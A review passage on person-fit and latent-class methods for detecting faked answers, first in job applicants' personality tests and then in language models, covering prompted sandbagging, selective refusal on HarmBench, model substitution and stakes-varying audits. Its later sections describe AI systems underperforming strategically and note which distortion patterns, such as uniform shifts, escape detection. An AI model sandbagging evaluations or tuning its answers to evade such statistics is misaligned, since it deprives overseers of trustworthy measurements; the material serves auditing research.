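A class of fakers should shrink when people have little reason to fake. The researchers tested this on 306 people who had answered the same personality items for career counselling, where exaggeration would only lead to bad advice. They kept the item parameters from the insurance applicants and estimated new class shares. The model put 80.7% in the traits-only class, 18.5% in the mixed class and 0.8% in the faking-only class.

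The difference is large, but counselling clients may differ from applicants in other ways. Seitz (2026), in *Disentangling Substantive Traits and Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, therefore used an experiment in which 1,070 people answered the same questionnaire twice, once honestly and once as if they were applying for a leadership position, with a financial incentive to fake well. Seitz fitted the three-class model separately to each set of answers, using 60 items.

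| Condition | Traits only | Mixed | Faking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 79.2% | 18.4% | 2.4% |
| Applying for a job | 39.8% | 57.1% | 3.1% |

The change in stakes clearly moved people from the traits-only class to the mixed class. Because the same people were in both conditions, their real traits and usual response styles can't explain the shift. It is therefore the best evidence that the mixed class is related to faking, although applying for a job might also prompt people to think of themselves as they are at work.

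The faking-only class hardly grew, and the intervals for its share overlapped, perhaps because few people completely ignore their own personality in an experiment. The class therefore lacks the experimental support that the mixed class has, yet it is the one for which Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser recommend warning employers that ordinary test scores are probably invalid.

The honest condition gives a rough false-positive rate. If everyone followed the instruction to answer honestly, the 20.8% of people assigned to the two faking classes were false positives. Some may have flattered themselves without meaning to, and Seitz suggests studying whether the faking factor also captures this self-deception. An employer could not have detected this problem from the model's classification probabilities. In the three applicant groups, people's average probability of belonging to their assigned class was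 between 93% and 97%, which implies few errors if the model is correct.

In the application condition, 60.2% of people were in one of the faking classes. This isn't exactly the model's power, because not everyone who was asked to fake will have done so. If the evidence for faking is normally distributed with equal spread in both conditions, the rates in the two conditions correspond to a power of about 28% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Zickar and Drasgow's person-fit index detected 26% of uncoached fakers at the same false-positive rate, although the two experiments used different questionnaires and instructions.

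A literature review that Seitz cites gives 30% as a central estimate of the share of applicants who fake. At that rate, if the model puts 60.2% of fakers and 20.8% of honest applicants in the faking classes, 55% of the people in those classes will be fakers. Even if it put every faker there, the figure would be only 67%. Misclassifying honest applicants also affects estimates of how common faking is. If the faking classes include every faker and 20.8% of honest applicants, the estimates of 56% to 73% for the three employers fall to between 44% and 66%.

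Seitz reports the share of people in each class, but not whether individuals moved between classes. The experiment would allow a more direct test, in which an analyst fixes the item parameters, classifies each person under both conditions, and checks whether those who moved to a faking class also changed their answers most.

### When applicants disagree about the ideal answer

The desirability ratings d_k are averages over the pilot sample, so the model assumes that all fakers have the same ideal in mind. When Kleinbub and Seitz reanalysed existing pilot ratings, they found three clusters of raters for most items, with 50% to 70% of raters in the largest. They then simulated how much such disagreement harms trait estimates, using the version of the model with a faking factor but only one class.

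The simulated questionnaires measured five traits with 6 or 12 items each, and 500 or 1,500 simulated people answered them. In the first study, people's views of desirability varied randomly around the average. This barely affected the correlation between estimated and true traits, even when the variation was as large as the greatest typical disagreement in the pilot ratings. In the second study, up to half the people belonged to groups that consistently preferred different answers. The correlations fell only slightly, and only when faking strongly influenced the answers.

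Accuracy declined noticeably in the third study, where up to half of the people ignored the content of individual items and always faked towards the same part of the scale. Some aimed for the highest answer and others for moderate agreement. The equation for the uniform shift helps explain why accuracy fell. People who always aim for the top have d_k = k on every item, so their faking works in the same direction as the trait, and the model tends to misclassify it as a high trait level.

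Even then, the model with a faking factor estimated traits better than one that ignored faking. However, the simulated answers came from a faking model, which favours the model with a faking factor. Kleinbub and Seitz based this study on a theoretical possibility, so it isn't known how many real applicants use such a constant strategy. The results also don't show whether the three-class model would put these people in the right class. A person who always chooses high answers might well look like an honest person with excellent traits.

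### A strategy for every answer

Seitz and Ulitzsch combined the three strategies with the idea of intermittent faking. In their model, each answer belongs to the traits-only, mixed or faking-only class. The person's general tendency to fake and the item's properties determine the probability of each class. A single answer contains little information about the strategy behind it, so the model also uses response time.

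Some earlier studies had found faking slower than honest answering, and others had found it faster. Seitz and Ulitzsch expected the mixed strategy to be slow, because a person must recall the truth and then improve on it. The faking-only strategy skips the first step. In a preliminary experiment, 72 people answered the same items in three ways. Their median time per item was 3.87 seconds when they answered honestly, 4.32 seconds when they embellished, and 3.67 seconds when they considered only desirability.

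The researchers then applied the model to the 1,824 police applicants. The median times were 5.86 seconds for traits-only answers, 6.50 for mixed answers and 4.74 for faking-only answers. The researchers built the slowness of the mixed answers into the model, so it is not an independent finding, although the data determined the size of the difference. They did not constrain the other two classes in this way, so the speed of the faking-only answers is better evidence for the theory. Times within each class varied by a couple of seconds, so a quick answer alone is weak evidence of faking.

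The estimated class shares depended heavily on whether people could change strategy.

| Analysis of the same police applicants | Traits only | Mixed | Faking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class per person | 48.7% | 47.0% | 4.2% |
| One class per answer, with response times | 48.6% | 25.9% | 25.5% |

The first row gives shares of people and the second gives shares of answers, so they needn't agree. But the comparison supports Brown and Böckenholt's suspicion about middle classes. In the item-level analysis, among applicants who gave the same kind of answer throughout, 614 gave traits-only answers, 17 gave faking-only answers, and none gave mixed answers. The people who faked mostly alternated between mixed and faking-only answers, and a model with one class per person would tend to put them in the mixed class. In simulations where people changed strategy, such models greatly overestimated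 the size of the mixed class and underestimated that of the faking-only class.

The estimated share of faking-only answers also varied widely between items, with 8.0% on one and 51.6% on another. Test developers could use such estimates to find and replace the items that people fake most.

The method is much too inaccurate for judging a particular answer. In simulations based on the estimates for the police applicants, it assigned 63.3% of answers to the right class when it used response times and 58.5% when it didn't. Calling every answer honest would have been right about 49% of the time. Seitz and Ulitzsch advise looking for general trends in a person or an item instead of interpreting single classifications.

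Seitz also checked whether these models help to recover people's honest scores. Each model estimated five traits for the 1,070 people in the experiment, using the answers they gave as applicants. Seitz then correlated these estimates with those from the same people's honest answers. A good correction for faking should raise the correlation.

| Model for the applicant answers | Average correlation with honest trait estimates |
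|---|---|
| No allowance for faking | 0.588 |
| Faking factor, one class for everyone | 0.608 |
| Three strategies, one class per person | 0.617 |
| Three strategies, one class per answer | 0.589 |
| Brown and Böckenholt's model | 0.395 |

The three-strategy model with one class per person did best, but the improvement was small. Leaving out the people in its faking-only class, for whom the model gives no meaningful trait estimates, raised the correlation to 0.631. Allowing people to change strategy between answers brought no clear benefit, and model fit was also better with one class per person in this experiment. This doesn't contradict the results for the police applicants, because real applicants may change strategy more often than participants in an experiment.

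Brown and Böckenholt's model did much worse than making no correction. It classed 71.3% of the answers as faked, which left few for estimating each person's traits. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Brown and Böckenholt had demonstrated the model on scores for whole scales, while Seitz applied it to single items with several answer options. But the result shows how a correction for faking can remove much of what an employer wanted to measure.

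## Person-fit tests on language models

Researchers apply person-fit statistics to a language model by treating it as a respondent and the prompts of a benchmark as items. Other models form the calibration sample. A scoring program, often another language model, scores each output 1 or 0. A 1 means a correct answer on a knowledge test, but it usually means a refusal on a benchmark of harmful requests, where θ therefore measures how strictly a model refuses.

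Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks totaling 5,255 prompts, and fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark. Human tests typically have thousands of respondents and a few dozen items, but here the items far outnumber the respondents, which makes the item parameter estimates unstable. The researchers split the models into two halves and picked the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 38% of their discrimination. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised this to 76%. The 2PL fitted better than the Rasch model on all eight benchmarks according to likelihood-ratio tests, but the Rasch model had the better BIC on seven, which the researchers attribute to BIC's heavy penalty for extra parameters.

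The respondents are also related to each other. Of the 192 models, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

The eight benchmarks measure more than one trait. Three factors, labeled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explain 77% of the variance in the models' trait estimates. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more requests that only look harmful, so they score badly on a benchmark that rewards answering those. An lz computed over all eight benchmarks as if they measured one trait would flag many models for such ordinary differences, so it makes sense to compute it within one benchmark.

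### Models told to be cautious

The audit used 196 items from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. The researchers instructed the models to be as cautious as possible and called this instruction "sandbagging". It resembles faking good, as when a job applicant exaggerates her conscientiousness, more than underperformance, because the models refused more and so looked safer than they usually are.

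The uniform instruction and the two selective ones each came in three framings: plain, with a persona, and with an incentive. The table shows how many runs lz flagged.

| Items covered by the instruction | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest harm category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Prompts with a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
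| Every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

These detection rates are high compared with those for human fakers, partly because the test is long, although the results for the plain framing barely changed when the researchers cut it to 100 items. The distortion was probably also cruder than a job applicant's. Each cell has only 10 or 11 runs, so the percentages are imprecise. Even if all 31 runs in the first row were independent, 28 out of 31 would be compatible with a true detection rate from 74% to 98%.

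The bottom row is mostly consistent with the argument that a uniform shift leaves no misfit. With the plain and persona framings, lz flagged 4 of 21 runs, while a false-positive rate of 10% would produce about two by chance. The incentive framing is the exception, perhaps because it made models more cautious on some items than on others, even though it applied to all of them.

### The cutoff and the value of a flag

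The researchers flagged any run with an lz of −0.87 or lower, because 10% of the 171 ordinary models, which answered without special instructions, scored in that range. Under a standard normal distribution, the 10% cutoff would be −1.28. If the ordinary models' lz values were normally distributed with a mean of 0, a cutoff of −0.87 would imply a standard deviation of 0.68. Estimating θ from the same answers can shrink the variance of lz by about this much, and the priors on the item parameters may contribute. An auditor who used −1.28 would flag fewer than 10% of ordinary models and probably miss some of the distorted runs.

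Setting the cutoff from real models was sensible, but the item parameters were fitted to the same models and so fit them better than they fit new ones. With two parameters for each of 196 items and 171 models, a new honest model's log-likelihood would be lower than a calibration model's by about 392 / 171, or 2.3, on average. On a test of this length, that is roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is enough to raise the false-positive rate for new models from 10% to 15% or more. The priors should reduce this effect, and testing the cutoff on models left out of the calibration would show how much of it remains.

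Suppose the false-positive rate really is 10%, and 5% of the models an auditor tests distort their answers selectively. Out of 1,000 models, a statistic with 90% power flags 45 of the 50 that distort and 95 of the 950 that don't, so only 32% of the flags are correct. At a false-positive rate of 15%, that figure falls to 24%. The researchers describe the 10% rate as a choice about how many genuine models an auditor is willing to re-examine. That is a reasonable way to use such a flag, since re-examining a model does little harm compared with falsely accusing an examinee.

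### Comparison with earlier answers

To detect uniform distortion, the researchers estimated θ again from 40 items and compared it with the model's earlier estimate. Caution on every item raised θ by a median of 1.69, while selective caution raised it by 0.24 to 0.35. The comparison detected 84% of the uniformly distorted runs, including every plain and persona run that lz had missed.

Flagging a model if either test was positive caught 94% to 97% of runs for each kind of distortion. But two tests also produce more false alarms than one, and the researchers give no false-positive rate for the combination. A large change in θ can also occur without distortion, if the company has updated the model or the service that hosts it is running a different one under the same name.

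A third test checks for such substitutions by comparing a model's answers, item by item, with a stored set of its earlier ones. Of 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were too close in θ to separate with 40 items from any benchmark, but even these pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items across the eight benchmarks. When the researchers collected new answers from 16 services, 500 items were enough to identify 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them.

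This test also needs its own null distribution, because a model can give different results on the same items. On one benchmark, models disagreed with their own earlier results on a median of 2.8% of items. On another, where a small change in wording could change the score, the median was 25%. On that second benchmark, one service disagreed with its answers from two months earlier on 33.6% of items, whereas repeated collection had produced only 2.0% disagreement. The service's behaviour had evidently changed, but the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

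All the distorted runs came from models following an instruction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to catch than ones that vary their answers more cleverly, and that their experiments don't show whether the tests would detect a model trained to evade them.

### Misfit in weak models

Other studies have found substantial misfit in models that weren't told to distort their answers. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 71 models 1,100 multiple-choice questions on eleven medical topics. They removed questions that didn't measure the same ability as the rest of their topic, leaving 645, and fitted a 2PL model to each topic. Their person-fit statistic, Zh, is a version of lz, and they treated values below −1.96 as misfit.

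Misfit occurred at all levels of ability but was most common among weak models. Most models that had θ below −1 on a topic but got three or more of its very hard questions right fell below the cutoff. Luo and colleagues call this "format brittleness", meaning that the models respond to the surface form of a question instead of its content, but elsewhere they leave the cause open for any particular model.

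Guessing is another possible explanation. As in the earlier example of a wrong item model, ignoring guessing produces false flags mainly among weak respondents, because they pass more hard items than the model predicts. The medical data show the same pattern. A model with a guessing parameter would help separate the two explanations, but 71 respondents are very few for estimating such a model.

A format problem seems likely for the weakest model, a small version of CodeLlama. It got 9.6% of the easy questions and 13.7% of the medium ones right, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The prompt required only a single letter, and the scoring program treated any other output as a failure to follow instructions. A model that could answer some medical questions but kept adding explanations could score this low.

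Luo and colleagues also label models as insensitive to difficulty if they do better on a harder group of questions than on an easier one. This criterion is much too loose. Their list includes a model whose success rates differed by 0.5 percentage points, which is about one question, and another whose difference rounds to zero. But Codex Mini got 88.5% of the very easy questions right and 98.1% of the easy ones, a reversal large enough to deserve an explanation.

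HarmBench may have a similar problem with its item model. It was the only safety benchmark on which the 3PL, the model with a guessing parameter, had the lowest AIC. A language model can't guess a refusal, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that a lenient judge has the same effect, because it sometimes scores a harmful answer as safe. A language model that rarely refuses would then pass some hard items because of the judge's errors, which would lower its lz.

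Language models can also have different strengths. In the medical study, Kimi K2 ranked around tenth overall but beat the top model, GPT-5, by almost one standard deviation on communication skills. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) accounts for such differences by extending the Rasch model. It places language models and questions in a shared space, and the chance of success depends on the distance between them as well as on θ and the item's difficulty. An uneven profile that would look aberrant under the ordinary Rasch model can then fit well. However, the extended model may also fit selective distortion and so fail to flag it, since a language model that refuses unusually often in one category of harm also has an uneven profile.

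Benchmark designers can use misfit to check their data instead of the models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) checks item pairs model by model and computes the share in which a model does worse on the easier item, which is in effect a Guttman error count. It accepts a benchmark's data for a Rasch analysis only if this share is at most 0.3 and three other conditions are met. A high share casts doubt on whether the Rasch model fits the data set as a whole, and if it doesn't, an individual model's errors are hard to interpret.

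### Comparing models with people

Detecting whether a student used a chatbot is a different problem, because the calibration sample consists of people. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024) assumes that different multiple-choice questions are hard for people and for chatbots, and reports that person-fit statistics detect the difference. Florida State University describes similar work by Hanson and Sorenson on chemistry exams. On some attempts ChatGPT got every easier question wrong and every hard one right, as Ben did on the six-item test, and Rasch fit statistics identified ChatGPT's answers with almost 100% accuracy.

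That accuracy probably won't last, because models have become much better at exams since then, and a chatbot that answers everything correctly leaves no pattern to examine. A student who asks a chatbot about only a few questions will also be harder to catch than one who copies the whole exam. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compares learners with six chatbots, some of them recent, to find items that are easier or harder for chatbots than their overall performance would predict. An examiner could use such items much as Zickar and Drasgow used their list of fakeable items.

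Generated answers can also be too orderly. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, took 14 questions about digital skills that 6,245 Korean adults had answered on a four-point scale. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer them in the role of 1,300 invented people whose age, sex, region and education matched the population.

Infit was calculated for each item across respondents, rather than for each respondent across items, using item parameters from the human answers. For 12 of the 14 items, the generated answers had an infit between 0.45 and 0.68. The human values ranged from 0.80 to 1.27. The language model also rarely chose the lowest answer. On the computer questions, it did so 0.2% of the time, compared with 21.5% for people. Nearly all of these generated respondents would pass a cutoff that flags only disordered answers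 (high infit), and they would appear to be exceptionally good respondents.

Song and Hong think the model answered almost mechanically after reading the description of the person. When they repeatedly generated answers for the same 200 invented people, the answers varied only about a third as much as the human item parameters implied. Each question went to the model in a separate request, so the orderliness can't come from the model remembering its earlier answers.

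When Song and Hong calibrated the items on the generated answers alone, the fit statistics no longer showed this orderliness. The item difficulties and thresholds spread out, and infit looked much as it does for people. Whether a generated response pattern is aberrant therefore depends on who is in the calibration sample. Song and Hong do not regard low infit as a detector of synthetic answers, because it did no better than counting how often respondents chose the lowest category.

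### Questionnaires and clinical validity scales

Personality questionnaires often contain validity scales, which check whether someone's answers can be meaningfully interpreted. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave language models the second edition of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which has 567 true-or-false statements. They excluded one model, Falcon-7B Instruct, because it answered "true" 96% of the time. They also used the scale that counts contradictory answers to related statements. When scores on this scale were above the usual limit for people, answers within the inventory's other scales no longer agreed reliably with each other.

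So the scales detect the crudest failures in models, as they do in people. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) found that five of 56 models gave the same number for every item of a 300-item questionnaire, whether the item described a trait or its opposite. Four of the five were small, but a general tendency to favour one end of the answer scale regardless of an item's content persisted in more capable models.

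A normal profile is harder to define. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in their scores. This dimension partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about feelings and bodily experiences. A model that claims to sleep badly may be aberrant among models even though its answer would be ordinary for a person. If most models share a distortion, calibrating the statistic on a sample of models will make that distortion look normal.

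Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, borrowed the idea of validity scales for a different kind of self-report. Twenty models answered 524 test items, and after most answers each model had to keep or withdraw the answer and bet or decline to bet that it was correct. Cacioli wanted to know whether these choices carried any information about which answers were right. He defined six indices and named them after clinical scales:

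| Index | What it measures |
|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers the model keeps |
| K | Share of wrong answers the model bets on |
| F | Share of answers it withdraws on items where at least 85% of models keep theirs |
| Fp | Share of correct answers it withdraws |
| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers it withdraws |
| TRIN | Share of its more frequent choice, keep or withdraw |

Only F compares a model with the group, as a person-fit statistic does. The others mostly need an answer key, which no personality questionnaire has. Cacioli classed a model's confidence as invalid if L was at least 0.95, F or Fp was at least 0.50, or RBS was above 0. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B failed. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all of its correct answers, and Qwen 80B Think kept 97% of its wrong ones.

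As the central test of the method, Cacioli correlated keeping an answer with its being correct. The average correlation was 0.18 for the other sixteen models and −0.20 for the invalid four. He describes this correlation as algebraically independent of the indices, but it isn't. If c is the share of correct answers and k the share the model keeps, then

r = −RBS × √( c(1 − c) / (k(1 − k)) ).

A model's RBS is above 0 exactly when its correlation is negative. Three of the four invalid models failed on RBS, so the rule guaranteed most of the difference between the valid and invalid groups.

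The RBS rule also does not account for chance. Gemma 1B failed with an RBS of only 0.028. In Cacioli's simulations of a model that keeps or withdraws answers at random, RBS had a standard deviation of 0.07 around zero, so about half of such models would pass this rule. Cacioli counts one simulated model as correctly passed even though it kept a random 80% of its answers, so its choices contained no information.

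A shorter version of the screen deals with some of these problems. Cacioli acknowledges in the corrected version of *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) that the classifications published in the first release did not come from the procedure as implemented. The new version classifies a model's confidence as valid only if it measurably tracks correctness, and as indeterminate if there is too little evidence. Two models stayed confident on 96% of their errors but made too few errors for a verdict. The screen needs between 35 and 139 errors, so it will be difficult to apply to the most accurate models unless the test is very long or very hard.

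Before this correction, Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, had checked the screen against a practical use of confidence, deciding which answers to accept. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.62 for fourteen models with valid confidence and 0.36 for three with invalid confidence, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A large difference remained when he screened models on half of the items and tested them on the other half, so it isn't just chance in a particular set of answers. But the models and items were the ones he had used to develop the method. Uninformative confidence is also different from deception, and Cacioli makes no claim about why a model's confidence is uninformative.

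### Models told to do badly

Clinicians use a separate method to detect people who feign memory loss or other impairments. On a test with two options per question, someone who knows nothing gets about half of the answers right, so someone who scores well below half must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models told to underperform. None of the twelve combinations it tested produced scores significantly below chance, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026).

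One of the models, Llama-3-8B, had instead favoured certain answer positions. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, examined this in two small Llama models using 2,000 ten-option questions. He compared honest answering with six instructions to do badly. The table shows Llama-3-8B's results for honest answering and three of the instructions. Evenness is 1 if the model chooses all ten letters equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

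| Instruction | Correct | Most frequent letter | Evenness | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38% | 14% | 0.97 | – |
| Vague request to do badly | 30% | 23% | 0.92 | −0.57 |
| Explicit request to underperform | 22% | 50% | 0.70 | −0.37 |
| Most elaborate request | 10% | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The last column works like the slope of a person response function. A negative correlation means that the model still did worse on the questions that had been hard for it when it answered honestly. With the most elaborate request, the model apparently ignored the questions and chose the same letter almost every time. Its score was no lower than chance, because always choosing one letter is right about one time in ten.

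A check on answer positions would catch the second and third requests but not the vague one. Under the vague request, the model lost more than a fifth of its correct answers but spread its choices almost as evenly as before. Cacioli's two criteria, uneven positions and insensitivity to difficulty, agreed on only half of the instructions. An auditor would also have trouble using the second criterion, because it relies on honest answers to estimate each question's difficulty. Difficulty could be estimated from other models' answers instead, which would make the check an ordinary person-fit analysis, but Cacioli didn't try this.

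The models were small, and larger ones may be able to follow the elaborate request without defaulting to one answer letter. If they did, their scores should drop below chance, and the clinicians' method would work again.

### Latent classes

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a mixture IRT model to the answers of AI systems. One obstacle is the small number of models. On the 196 HarmBench items, a second mixed Rasch class would add nearly 200 parameters. With 171 models, the second class would improve BIC only if it raised the log-likelihood by about 500, or 3 per model. Related models might well produce such a rise, since they refuse similar prompts. The classes could then simply be Qwen models and all other models. Vasiliuk and colleagues found that models' answers to the Minnesota inventory cluster by family and fine-tuning.

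A confirmatory class, such as one that refuses every prompt in one category of harm, would need far less data. An analyst could also use many runs of a single model as the sample instead of many models. Neither approach would solve the problem of naming the classes. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding items that work differently in different groups, points out that latent classes may differ only in their trait distributions, and that a fitted mixture can't establish which process produced them.

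The closest work concerns students who may have used AI. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) fits a mixture model to pairs of exam scores from 59 students in one class. In one latent class, a student's two scores are related in the usual way, and in the other they are not. To check whether honest students could produce the same data, the study also simulates groups of students whose scores are all related in the usual way but whose real proficiency changes by different amounts between the exams. It draws no conclusion from the estimated size of the suspicious class alone.

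## Does pattern inconsistency suit strategic AI systems?

Some AI systems do underperform on purpose in tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites experiments by van der Weij and colleagues, in which leading language models hid selected abilities on instruction, and work by Meinke and colleagues, in which some models underperformed strategically of their own accord. An auditor who wants to treat misfit as evidence of such behaviour has to assume four things:

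1. The distortion affects some items more than others.
2. Honest models that resemble the suspect are available for comparison.
3. The misfit comes from strategy and not from an honest cause, such as memorized questions or uneven training.
4. The system does not adapt its answers to the statistic.

### Tests that mix topics

A system with something to hide has a reason to distort its answers selectively, because if it conceals only its skill at hacking, it still looks useful for everything else. Whether this produces misfit also depends on the test. If every item is a hacking task and the system underperforms evenly across them, its answers look like those of a weaker honest model. The auditor therefore has to include items on other topics as well.

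Mixing topics complicates detection, because honest models are also better at some topics than at others. With the few dozen items of a typical human test, chance hides much of this unevenness. With the thousands of items in a benchmark, chance is almost negligible, and the unevenness of honest models sets the limit on detection.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analyzed the scores of 1,000 open models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Ability in science and mathematics correlated at 0.965 with ability in the other subjects. If both abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − 0.965)) = 0.26 among honest models. Hiding one standard deviation of ability in science and mathematics would therefore shift a model's gap by nearly four times the gap's standard deviation. A cutoff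 that flags 5% of honest models would catch about 98% of models that hid this much ability.

This comparison works less well on safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.65 between refusal strictness and contextual harm, two of their three factors. At that correlation, the gap between the two traits has a standard deviation of 0.84 among honest models, and the same cutoff would catch only about a third of models that shifted one trait by one standard deviation. Both calculations assume normal distributions and perfectly measured traits, so they give upper limits on the detection rate for this kind of comparison.

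### The comparison group

Auditors can't easily get more models the way developers of human tests can recruit more people. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add an independent respondent. In their simulations, the standard errors of the item parameters fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving them took four times as many models.

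Leaderboards can overstate the number of distinct models. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. Item difficulty estimates from two random halves of the sample had a correlation of 0.99, but both halves contained close relatives of the same base models, so this doesn't show that the same questions would be hard for a new family of models.

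There is some evidence that model families differ in their response patterns. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU records for 6,544 model entries and plotted estimated ability against average performance on questions about government and politics. The models fell into separate bands, one of them mostly Mistral derivatives. The bands nearly merged when each question was weighted by its discrimination, so the families differed in which questions they did well on. An honest model from a family with few members in the sample might therefore misfit.

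An auditor could try to estimate separate item parameters for each developer, but there are too few models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the HarmBench safety benchmark, covered only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and it does not treat group-specific estimates from samples that small as established.

Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimation. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than other models. An item response model treats errors shared by all the language models as item difficulty, and it would do the same with a shared distortion.

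Human test-takers can't replace the missing models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared 18 models with students on American school tests and English reading tests. It correlated the probability that a model gave to the right answer with the share of students who chose it. On the most favourable set of items, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. In an analysis based on human item parameters, some fourth-grade history items produced significant negative correlations.

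Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated with human difficulties at 0.39 for college-admission mathematics and only 0.13 for American medical licensing questions. For 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest, more than nine in ten models answered correctly. A language model answering honestly would therefore have a very unusual response pattern compared with medical students.

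### Item parameters that move

Item parameters estimated from even a good sample of models may be wrong if the test changes. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same MMLU questions in seven. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between languages on the mathematics problems was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination.

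They then compared the difficulty of individual items with that of the English versions, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. Difficulty had changed significantly for 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the MMLU questions. The average change was 1.14 units for mathematics and 1.50 for MMLU. Swahili was the most affected language on MMLU, with 69% of its questions changing in difficulty.

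Changes of this size would invalidate a person-fit analysis that used the English parameters. In a test of 250 Rasch items with difficulties spread evenly over the usual six values, translation might make half the items at each difficulty one unit harder and the other half one unit easier. An average model's θ estimate would stay about right, but a cutoff of −1.645 on lz would flag about 46% of honest average models instead of 5%, because some "easy" items would now be hard and vice versa. The false-positive rate would be even higher on a longer test.

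The remedy is to estimate the parameters separately in each language. Dhar and colleagues studied only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the shifts may differ in larger ones, which could be more fluent in Swahili. Parameters may also become outdated as new models appear. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that items informative now may not be informative for future models.

An auditor who compares a model with its stored earlier results could also mistake the effect of a scoring change for strategic behaviour. Takayama and Shimizu had records for 22 models from two leaderboards. One recorded the probability of the right answer, and the other recorded only whether the answer was right. The second leaderboard tended to give higher ability estimates, mainly because of this difference.

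### Honest causes of misfit

An honest model can show misfit if its answers depend on several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* rejects the idea that a single tendency to refuse explains the answers to HarmBench, which contains ordinary harmful requests, requests with a context passage, and requests for copyrighted text. A model that reproduces song lyrics but refuses to help with weapons may treat copyright differently from other harms. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this mixture by using only the ordinary requests for their audit, though even these cover different categories of harm.

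The direction of the misfit can help rule out some explanations. A model that has memorized published questions unexpectedly passes hard items, whereas a model that hides an ability fails easy ones. The two patterns can overlap, because memorized answers also raise the estimated θ, which makes ordinary failures on other items look more surprising. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind would show whether its successes depended on memory.

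Uneven training is harder to rule out. Suppose a developer has removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data. The model will then fail easy biology questions that other models of its general ability pass, which is the same pattern an auditor would expect from a model hiding its biological knowledge.

One approach is to specify what a strategic agent would do differently from an incompetent one. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) does this for a simplified decision problem and uses the model to construct tests based only on behaviour, for auditors who cannot inspect the system's internal workings. This resembles Levine and Drasgow's likelihood ratio, which also requires a model of the aberrant behaviour. The tests are only as good as their assumptions about the agent's goals, and real language models are much harder to describe than an agent in a small decision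 problem.

### Varying the stakes

The best way to distinguish strategic underperformance from gaps left by uneven training is probably to give the same model the same questions under different descriptions of what depends on the result. Missing knowledge should lower the score under every description, while the effect of strategic underperformance should vary with the stakes described, if the system treats the descriptions as true. Researchers can rarely do this with people, who remember the questions.

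The auditor can ask a model each question many times in separate sessions. Suppose she asks 50 biology questions, each 20 times under each of two descriptions, and the answers vary independently between sessions. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is at most 2.2 percentage points, so even a drop of five points would be noticeable. Repetition helps less if the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

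The experiment also needs a control, because wording changes unrelated to stakes may also change a model's answers. The auditor could measure this variation with several neutral rewordings and check whether changing the stakes has a larger effect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' incentive framing doesn't provide such a test, since it came with an instruction to distort.

A null result would be ambiguous, because the system may be honest or it may treat both descriptions as parts of a test and distort its answers equally under each. Job applicants know that the job exists, but a language model may have good reason to doubt whatever it is told about the consequences of its answers.

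### What consistent distortion would require

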